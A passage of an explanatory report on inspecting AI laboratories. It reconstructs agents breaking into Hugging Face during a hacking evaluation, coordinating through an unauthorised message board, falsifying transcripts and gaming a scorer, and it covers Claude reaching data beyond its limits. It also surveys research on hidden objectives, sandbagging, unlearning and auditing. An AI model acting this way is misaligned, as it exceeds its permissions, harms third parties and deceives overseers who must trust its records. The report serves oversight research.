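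She would do better to ask about decisions. She could ask each of the 74 people who could not explain the method in the second case which large runs they approved, which they stopped and why, then compare the answers with the cluster's logs. Suppose 80 percent of spokespersons get this badly wrong but only 10 percent of real authors do. About 14 spokespersons and 6 authors would fail, so a second failure would raise the chance that someone is a spokesperson to roughly 70 percent. Among the 54 or so who passed, that chance would fall to about 7 percent.

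These figures also assume that a spokesperson coached on the method has not been coached on the decisions, and that the laboratory has not altered the logs. Inspectors can reduce both risks by choosing which runs to ask about, preferably from records held by a supplier of computing power, and by not announcing their choices beforehand.

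## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation: reconstructing events from agents' records

A researcher who has not followed her agents' work cannot reliably say whether they did anything she didn't ask for. OpenAI was in that position in July 2026. Its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and the company found out a week after the attack had ended. Three outside researchers then tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Their investigation is the closest thing so far to an inspection of work done by AI agents, although OpenAI invited it and set its terms.

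The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to use a particular flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of text, which would prove that it had broken in. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were accidentally impossible, because the software could not be broken into through that flaw. OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July and meant to keep them separate from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave notes for others in a software store they all shared. About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attacking agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

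### Who at OpenAI knew what

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym agents, but nothing yet connected them with Hugging Face. A day later, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had also found the storage account. The IAEA had similarly matched serial numbers with suppliers' records.

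If an inspector had asked OpenAI's managers on 18 July whether their agents had attacked anyone, they would presumably have sincerely said no. But some of their colleagues already knew part of what had happened. In late May an internal team had seen an agent use an earlier message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff following up an alert linked it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents were still unaware of the message board in early July. An on-call engineer would have been a better witness than any of them. Inspectors in Iraq questioned everyone from managers to security guards, partly because junior staff may know things their managers don't.

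### Three visits and 1,300 transcripts

The investigators published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits, because the first records they received had large gaps.

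The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. At their request, OpenAI added some 200 transcripts, and late on the last day of the first visit it handed over the whole board, all 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and only about 63,000 were separate messages. OpenAI's staff had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the transcripts included the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

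For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts. The investigators already had some of them. They sampled another 100 messages, and this time they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six to a likely author, but could not trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity, though because parts of the transcripts were missing, they could read only a little over 90 percent of it.

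Inspectors could use this test in other cases where agents leave two separate records of the same events. The IAEA did something similar in Iraq when it learned the country's filing system well enough to ask for missing reports. But the test requires one fairly complete record to start from. If a laboratory deleted a project's messages along with its transcripts, the remaining records could match perfectly.

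The fuller collection also helped the investigators correct a basic misunderstanding. The word PHASEONE appeared constantly in the messages, and they at first took it for a stage of a large project. On the third visit they realised it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others. Albright had a similar problem with "availability" in Iraq's reports on its electromagnetic machines. A participant could have explained either word in a sentence, but the agents' runs had ended, so the investigators could not ask them.

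### What came from staff, agents and logs

Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers who were looking into the incident and who, like them, had reconstructed the attack from records. Inspectors in Iraq would have counted these researchers as spokespersons, since none of them had done the work. They were still useful because they knew how OpenAI had assembled the records and trained the models. Several said the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One said OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, which might explain why they took assignments from agents they had never met. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue this because OpenAI's terms excluded questions about training.

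Most of the story came from the agents' messages and written reasoning, which showed who discovered what, who assigned work to whom, and what the agents wrote about the rules. OpenAI's staff could not have supplied any of this from memory. Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none that had tried to.

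System logs were the hardest records to obtain. The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for the technical course of the break-in. The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent checked a clock. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated each one from the known times around it. The estimates were typically 12 seconds out, but the worst was out by about nine hours. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions for comparison.

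Some gaps remained that logs could presumably have filled. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was.

### Inferring the agents' motive

An agent's motive here means the goal that best explains what it wrote and did. The investigators concluded that most of the agents searched Hugging Face for clues to how their answers would be scored, whereas early coverage, such as The Decoder's, described them as breaking in to steal solutions to the test. The agents already had the answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym, and they inferred from it that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject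 a string obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings.

This would have been hard to guess from network logs, since agents looking for answers and agents looking for information about the scorer would download many of the same files. The evidence comes mainly from the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An AI model labelled every reason it found in each transcript.

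| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also chose a main reason for each agent, naming the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. The investigators, who had no time to check the labels in detail, warn that these two motives were often hard to separate. Nearly every agent mentioned both, so the ranking depends on the model's least reliable judgement.

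Together with the labels, the agents' earlier actions make it almost certain that the scorer was a major motive, though the figure of 60 percent is only a rough estimate. Before the attack, most of the work on the message board went into ways of deceiving the scorer. Some agents even gave up their own chance of passing to send back information about it, which an agent that only wanted the answer to its own task would have had no reason to do.

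### Investigators who delegated their own research

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of free credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked these pages and read selected passages of the transcripts, but they often had to rely on the agents' account for the rest, much as a researcher does when she delegates her experiments and reads the summary.

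They caught some of the mistakes late. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

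GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. About 5 percent of the agents ran on it, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but doubted that they would have noticed if it had. Inspectors could reduce the risk of being deceived by having another developer's model read the same transcripts, if the inspected party would give a competitor's product access to them.

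### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, agents had deliberately falsified the record of a command or its result. The investigators judged that the agents were practising ways to fool the scorer, and found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. All the falsified entries they identified were small tests and easy to recognise once somebody looked.

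The true share is probably higher. An early search for deception missed all the falsified entries, and the later search that found the 96 missed others, including one by the agent that started the message board. A flawless falsification might leave nothing to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would have had to progress from crude tests to flawless ones, so some cases of middling quality should have turned up. That argument is reasonable for the days they studied, but by 19 July agents had gained much more control over OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI copied the message board only on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the board by then, but could not rule it out.

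Agents can also delete evidence. Fortune (2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents running an Anthropic model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the traces.

During the Iraq inspections, the IAEA checked forged papers about uranium from Niger against genuine correspondence. An inspector can similarly compare a transcript with the message board or the victim's logs. But the falsified transcripts were mostly genuine, unlike the Niger papers, so a reader who checked a few pages at random could easily miss the false ones.

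Inspectors would also find it harder to know whom to blame. When a government hands over a forged document about its own weapons, they have good reason to suspect the government. Here the agents falsified records of their own work, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had any part in it. A laboratory that hands over false transcripts may not know they are false, or it may have falsified them itself and blamed its agents. To find out which, an inspector would need a copy that neither the laboratory nor its agents could have changed, such as one an outside party stored while the agents were still running.

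### How far to trust written reasoning

The investigators' account of the agents' motives depends on the agents having written down their real reasons. The investigators searched for agents that had shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, even though at least a fifth of the agents had shown interest in tampering with the record of their actions. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning, and the investigators suspect this is why the agents paid so little attention to who might read it.

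Training on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning much less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model's behaviour had improved far more than it had. Before relying on a model's reasoning, an inspector should interview the developer's staff who ran the training, who should be able to say whether they trained on the reasoning, deliberately or by accident.

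An agent's reasoning can also be sincere but mistaken. The agent that started the message board later wrote that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently unaware of how much it had inspired them. An inspector should still ask for the written reasoning, because any mention of a restricted goal is a strong lead. She learns much less from finding no such mention, especially if the developer trained on the reasoning.

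### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records came from the last week of that period. The terms excluded the message boards from May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They also excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The Decoder reported in July that METR had publicly urged that such investigations examine where agents' motives come from. The investigators could not question the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away.

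OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them disclose the removal, and they stated that it had not. Their private draft contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others, marking places where they were unsure what an agent had meant. They took no payment apart from the credits.

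Critics thought the team far too small and the range of dates and questions far too narrow. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite the team back. Wijk and colleagues concede part of this, writing that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for extending the visits, answering questions and sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

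The inspectors in Iraq had broad legal rights but poor cooperation, which was roughly the opposite problem. OpenAI's staff cooperated well within limits the company set. Those limits probably did little harm to the findings about what the agents did in the week of the attack, which the investigators could check against two large sets of records. The limits weakened any explanation of why OpenAI's models behaved that way more, because the investigators could not examine the training. Evaluators already working inside the company would at least not have had to negotiate for access after the attack.

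### What Anthropic found later

Anthropic's agents have also done things nobody asked them to. Anthropic's October review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes some of the milder cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

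A more serious case went unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts in July and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. AI agents carried out the search, which missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August, while gathering records that METR had requested.

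Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. A restricted training experiment on a company's own cluster might not use the internet, however, so a scan like this could miss it. To find one, inspectors would have to search for different signs and would need someone who knows what such an experiment looks like in a transcript.

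## Questioning the model: what experiments show about extracting hidden knowledge

If a researcher can't explain what her agents did, and their transcripts are missing or falsified, inspectors might question the AI model itself. A new session has no memory of earlier runs, but the model may hold other knowledge that its developer has not disclosed, such as a restricted method it learned from internal documents during training. To test how well auditors can extract such knowledge, researchers have trained models to conceal information and then had people or AI agents try to uncover it.

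### What a model offers as a witness, and what it lacks

An inspector in Iraq could surprise a scientist with a question only once. An inspector with a copy of a model's weights could ask the same question in a thousand separate sessions, and nothing she said in one would affect the next. She could change a single word to see whether the answer changed. She could also record the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, and search them for information missing from its answers.

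However, copies of a model can't corroborate each other as people can, because they have the same weights. A developer that has trained one copy to give a false answer has trained them all. If 17 scientists deny that a programme exists, any of them might slip up. Iraq had to coach its scientists individually, and they still contradicted each other.

Inspectors can't give a model a reason to tell the truth. They could offer an Iraqi scientist asylum, and he might fear the consequences of being caught lying. A model's answers depend on its training and the text it receives, and the inspected party may have controlled both.

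Inspectors would also need proof that they were questioning the model that did the work. A laboratory could load an older version, or one it had trained further to remove certain knowledge. One safeguard is a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters a single weight. If a supplier of computing power had recorded the fingerprint while the agents were running, inspectors could check the laboratory's file against it. Without that record, they would largely have to trust the laboratory.

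Sometimes inspectors would have no model to question, as happened after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the agents.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged teams of human researchers to discover it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the same test and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, first learned from invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 preferences of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training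 taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal what it was doing.

To succeed, an auditor must do more than notice the chocolate. She must find the single explanation for all the model's odd behaviour, which is that it is exploiting what it has learned about faults in the scoring.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported results for AI agents that took the same test. The agents could chat with the model, analyse its internal activity and search its training data. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of runs. Many agents fixed on an early theory and did not look much further, so the researchers ran several at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers had used this test while developing the agent, so both figures may be somewhat inflated.

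The agents' success seems to have depended largely on access to the training data. They analysed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into patterns that people can often interpret. The agents could succeed if the researchers had trained this tool on the same documents as the model, but they failed if it had never processed the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that such a tool may essentially be a complicated way of searching for the incriminating documents. If so, inspectors would need those documents, which a laboratory with something to hide would be reluctant to provide.

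### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to do without the training data. They made two copies of the model under investigation. One copy learned to turn an activation, which is a list of numbers, into a few short passages of text, and the other learned to rebuild the activation from that text alone. They trained both copies together, rewarding text that led to an accurate reconstruction. They call the pair a natural language autoencoder.

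Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditing agents with this tool found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 percent of runs without access to the training data. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3 percent of runs, even with other tools for reading activations. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found text in the tool's translations that described this as a known bias of reward models. Some translations also named the fictional Oxford study.

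Reading the activations helped a great deal, but these auditors still failed at least 85 percent of the time. They also had the weights, since the two copies start out as the audited model. An inspector with only a chat interface could not have built the tool.

Agents that could search only the early training documents did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The invented study was in the early documents, and the agents limited to those documents found it almost at once. The agents with access to both seemed to assume that the problem had arisen late in training, and they spent most of their time searching the later data.

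The translations also contain mistakes. When Claude was completing a rhyme about a carrot, the tool produced a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that statements recurring at several points in the text were more reliable. They therefore read the output for themes and check it by other methods. UNMOVIC similarly warned inspectors working through interpreters in Iraq against picking apart a witness's exact words.

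The tool also takes too much computation to be practical on more than about ten thousand tokens of a transcript, because it writes about 500 tokens of explanation for every activation. Many transcripts from the Hugging Face attack ran to millions of tokens, so inspectors would have to choose a few passages to translate, and they would already need some idea of what had happened to choose well.

### What auditors can learn without reading activations

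Inspectors may not get access to a model's weights, because they are among a company's most valuable secrets. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues compared methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs with methods that read its activations. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One family gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions in code, and the third tailored its answers to the user's gender.

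The most effective methods required slightly more control than an ordinary chat window gives. In one, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. Such methods succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the coded instructions and the user's gender, but mostly failed with the secret word. Reading the model's activations also helped, but less. The auditors were small AI models that knew what kind of secret to look for, whereas an inspector might not know whether there was a secret.

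Cywiński and colleagues explain that reading activations often failed after a direct question because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, leaving little to find in its activations. The method worked better when the model was doing something that required the knowledge. Inspectors in Iraq similarly found that asking people about their everyday work exposed cover stories that direct accusations would not have.

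In an earlier draft of the same paper, reading activations looked much more effective at finding the secret word. The training examples were so few and so similar that they left an unnaturally strong trace in the model. The advantage shrank after Cywiński and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A secret that a model picked up during ordinary training, among billions of other texts, might be even harder to find.

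*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger comparison on 56 models, each built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing regulation of AI or secretly favouring a particular country. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Access it needed | Success rate |
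|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of another program's test conversations | Chat | 30.9% |
| A helper model that wrote many passages of plain text for the target to continue | Control over the format of the input | 58.0% |
| A helper model that got the target to write the user's side of conversations | Control over the format of the input | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote the opening words of many replies | Control over the format of the input | 51.6% |
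| A tool that adjusted activations to make answers more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best methods did not require the weights. The helper model seems to have been essential, because the same methods without it did no better than chat. Tools for reading activations helped somewhat with the easier models but often made the agent less successful on harder ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents underused the tools, could not separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn evidence into a theory. A more capable agent might do better, since the one they tested ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model.

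Success also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded more than 80 percent of the time when the model had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It did much worse when the model had learned from example conversations, and additional training against confessing nearly eliminated the tool's advantage. Inspectors might likewise find it easier to extract a research method that a model had read about than one it had learned through practice, but this is a guess, because AuditBench tested behaviours, not research methods.

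Every model in AuditBench had something to hide, so the results don't measure false accusations. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate.

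### Models that hide what they can do

Inspectors may also want to know the limits of a model's abilities. An agreement might restrict models above a certain level of ability, or a model's performance might suggest that a laboratory used more computing power than it declared. In either case, the laboratory has a reason to make its model look weak, just as Iraqi engineers sometimes pretended to be poorly trained.

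In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on certain tests unless the input contained a particular trigger, and three were honest. A second team had the weights of all five and 160 hours of working time to decide which were which. It could read answers, vary the questions and analyse activations, but it could not train the models.

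The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they confidently declared fit for use was one of the two that were underperforming. This model, called Cedar, had learned to imitate a much weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered eight without the trigger and eleven, the correct answer, with it. The weaker model answered six.

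One of the honest models, Yew, was a small model that the preparing team had padded with layers that did nothing. It looked large for its ability, and the auditors were 95 percent sure it was deliberately underperforming. Inspectors who compared a model's ability with the computing power behind it could make the same mistake about an honest laboratory that had wasted computing power.

In a second round, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models further. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, and the auditors correctly identified it as underperforming. They also cleared one honest model, but they became less suspicious of Oak, the other underperforming model, and ended with two correct classifications out of five. They ran out of time before training Oak on the relevant test. Later analysis found that this training would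 probably have exposed it.

Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. It was therefore better at measuring ability than at identifying deception. That could be enough for an agreement that limits what models can do, since an inspector would need to know how capable the model was but not why it had looked weaker before. To accuse the laboratory of cheating, she would need other evidence that somebody had made the model underperform on purpose.

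Real inspectors might do better than these auditors, who were not allowed to identify the published model behind each of the five models or compare the five with one another. They might also do worse, because the method Taylor and colleagues used to hide a model's ability may be unusually easy to undo by training. The exercise involved one team and ten models, including five in a practice round, so its scores are a poor guide to how often inspectors would succeed.

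### Recovering knowledge that a developer removed

A laboratory might try to remove knowledge of a restricted method from its model, either to hide it before an inspection or because an agreement required its removal. Researchers call this unlearning. Inspectors could train a copy of the model a little further and see whether the knowledge returned. They would need the weights, or at least permission to train the model.

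*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, concludes that many methods for removing a model's knowledge suppress it without erasing it, and that a small amount of training on related but harmless material can bring it back. The experiments in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) produced the same effect with training data that contained none of the removed content. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) suggests this happens because most methods mainly change the strongest components of a model's internal representations, and further training easily reverses those changes. Targeting weaker components made recovery harder in tests on potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity.

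Other recent methods also seem to last longer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers removed five topics from a model, retrained it on two of them, and asked it 60 questions about the other three. The model answered 3 of the 60 questions correctly after 200 steps of retraining and 9 after 1,000. An inspector who ran this test would learn little about the removed topics. But if she knew that a comparable model would normally answer most of the questions, she might rightly suspect that the laboratory had removed something.

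These tests are hard to use in an inspection because they require a comparison. Any model improves when it trains on a subject, so improvement is evidence that knowledge was removed only if the model improves faster than one that never had that knowledge. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) compared a model made to unlearn a tenth of its training data with another that had never trained on that tenth. When both were trained on a small sample of the missing material, the two stayed close throughout if the first had been treated with the best version of the paper's method. Inspectors would rarely have a matching model that had never learned the material, and even having one might not help against a removal method this good.

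Inspectors would also have to know what to look for. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) shows that removed knowledge tends to return after fewer training examples when those examples resemble the ones used to remove it. Inspectors don't know which examples the laboratory used. If they train the model on the wrong material and nothing returns, they cannot tell whether the model never had the knowledge, has lost it completely, or needs a different kind of example.

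### Reading activations after an incident

Inspectors who have an agent's transcript and the weights of the model that produced it can feed the text back through the model and closely reproduce the activations from the original run. They could never recreate a scientist's state of mind this way. This lets them examine an agent's decision months later, but if the transcript was falsified, the activations would correspond to events that never happened.

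In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum and told it to calculate the answer with a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. Translations of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the model supported this. An inspector reading only the transcript would have seen that the reported answer differed from the tool's, and could have suspected an attempt to deceive.

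Investigators have a growing need for such methods because models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 can do this, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic announced in December 2026 that it had shifted its focus over the past year from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

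According to Lindsey, translating activations into text is proving practical, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it. But the team considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence. This caution is credible because Anthropic developed the tools and has an incentive to advertise their success. Anthropic has full access to its own models and training data and still would not rely mainly on these tools, so inspectors with less access should not either.

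The investigations of the Hugging Face attack apparently did not use activations. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the word "activations" appears in neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report. He concludes that the main model only looked unreadable because nobody had read it. That is a little too hopeful, given how badly tools that read activations did on the harder models in AuditBench. Still, an inspection agreement could require laboratories to keep the weights of any model involved in an incident, so that investigators could at least try to read it.

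### What a model can do and what somebody did with it

Suppose an agreement forbids a training method, and an inspector gets a laboratory's model to write out a working version of it. The laboratory may have used the method and later trained the model on records of the project. But the model may also have learned the method from a published paper, or worked it out when asked. A model capable enough to run a laboratory's experiments can presumably devise some training methods that nobody has shown it. Even if the method did come from the laboratory, the inspector could not tell from the answer whether anyone had used it after the ban took effect.

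A record that a laboratory used a forbidden method is much stronger evidence than a model that can produce it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose 10 of 100 laboratories have used the method. Their models can all produce it, but so can the models of 45 of the 90 innocent laboratories. If a laboratory's model produces the method, the chance that the laboratory is guilty rises from 10 percent to only 18 percent (10 of 55). Now suppose inspectors search the computing clusters' logs and find runs that match the method at 6 guilty laboratories, plus a misleading match at 1 innocent laboratory. A match then means an 86 percent chance of guilt (6 of 7), and the log also shows the date of the run and how much computing power it used.

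Specific details can make a model's answer more like a record. The translated activations that named the Oxford study were strong evidence about the model's training, because the study existed only in the invented documents. Likewise, if a model gave the exact proportions of an unpublished mixture of training texts, or the internal name of a project, inspectors could check whether these details matched the laboratory's files. They would have to keep such details out of their questions, since the model could repeat them. A match would show only that the model had learned about the mixture or project, perhaps from a plan the laboratory never carried out.

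Anthropic's researchers once used a model in this way to learn about its training. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another foreign language. Translated activations suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated prompts into English while preparing the training data but left the answers in the original language. They needed to search the data to confirm this, and they found such examples there.

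A model's inability to produce the forbidden method does not prove that the laboratory never used it, even if inspectors could rule out that the knowledge was removed or that the model is deliberately underperforming. Ordinary use leaves an agent's weights unchanged, so an agent could run a forbidden experiment hundreds of times without getting any better at describing the method. The company's bill for computing power would still show that something had run.

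## The 2025 draft AI agreement: researcher interviews, resident auditors and challenge inspections

Inspectors need the right to see a laboratory's bills and transcripts and to question its staff. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out such rights in treaty language. Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to control it. Scher and his colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the agreement.

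The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs of more than 10²². It also restricts research, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The MIRI team cites a trend in which that requirement falls by about a factor of three a year. Article VIII covers work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on more efficient AI chips.

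This research would be harder to detect than a large training run. The draft leaves clusters unmonitored if they are equivalent to 16 or fewer Nvidia H100 chips. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40 percent of its peak speed, would perform 10²² operations in about 18 days. That is enough for a hundred small experiments of 10²⁰ operations each, and a laboratory might not have to report any of them. The MIRI team concedes that some forbidden projects might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

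For the larger runs that need approval, inspectors would have a good way to find restricted research without interviewing anyone. The laboratory would have to let them examine all its training code and data, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. An unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of restricted research even if AI agents had invented it and nobody could explain it.

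### Whom the inspectors would question

Article IX lists several ways to check compliance with the research ban. American and Chinese inspectors could interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields. They could also track where these people are employed and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

The number of interviews looks manageable. The MIRI team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, starting from the contributor lists of six leading models, which total 2,708 names. If two inspectors could prepare and hold one interview every working day, 20 pairs could interview all 5,000 researchers once a year. Far fewer researchers may be essential to developing a frontier model. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the huge computing budget needed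 to develop one.

Tracking employment has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Inspectors would learn less from tracking the employment of people who use AI agents, because a researcher can hold the same harmless job all year while her agents do forbidden research that would otherwise take a team.

The draft allows the researcher's home state to oversee an interview "to ensure no misconduct", whereas Resolution 1441 let inspectors exclude Iraqi officials. An overseer could protect the researcher from bullying, but she might also be afraid of the overseer. She would have reason to be careful, because every government would have to punish restricted research, and the MIRI team thinks the penalties may need to be severe. Article X forbids criminal action against people who report violations in good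 faith, but it is unclear whether this would protect someone who admitted her own part in one.

Governments would also have to provide a secure way for researchers to report restricted discoveries they made by accident. But a researcher could not report a discovery her agents had made if she had not read that part of their work.

### Fewer people who could talk

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and elsewhere, treats interviews as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. The others are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence, security features inside AI chips, and two kinds of monitoring device outside the chips. Interviews are cheap, have ample precedent and could start at short notice, whereas the technical methods still need a lot of research. But Baker and colleagues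 say it is unclear how reliable interviews are, because that depends on how well the people involved can lie. More reliable lie detectors would help, but the paper does not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

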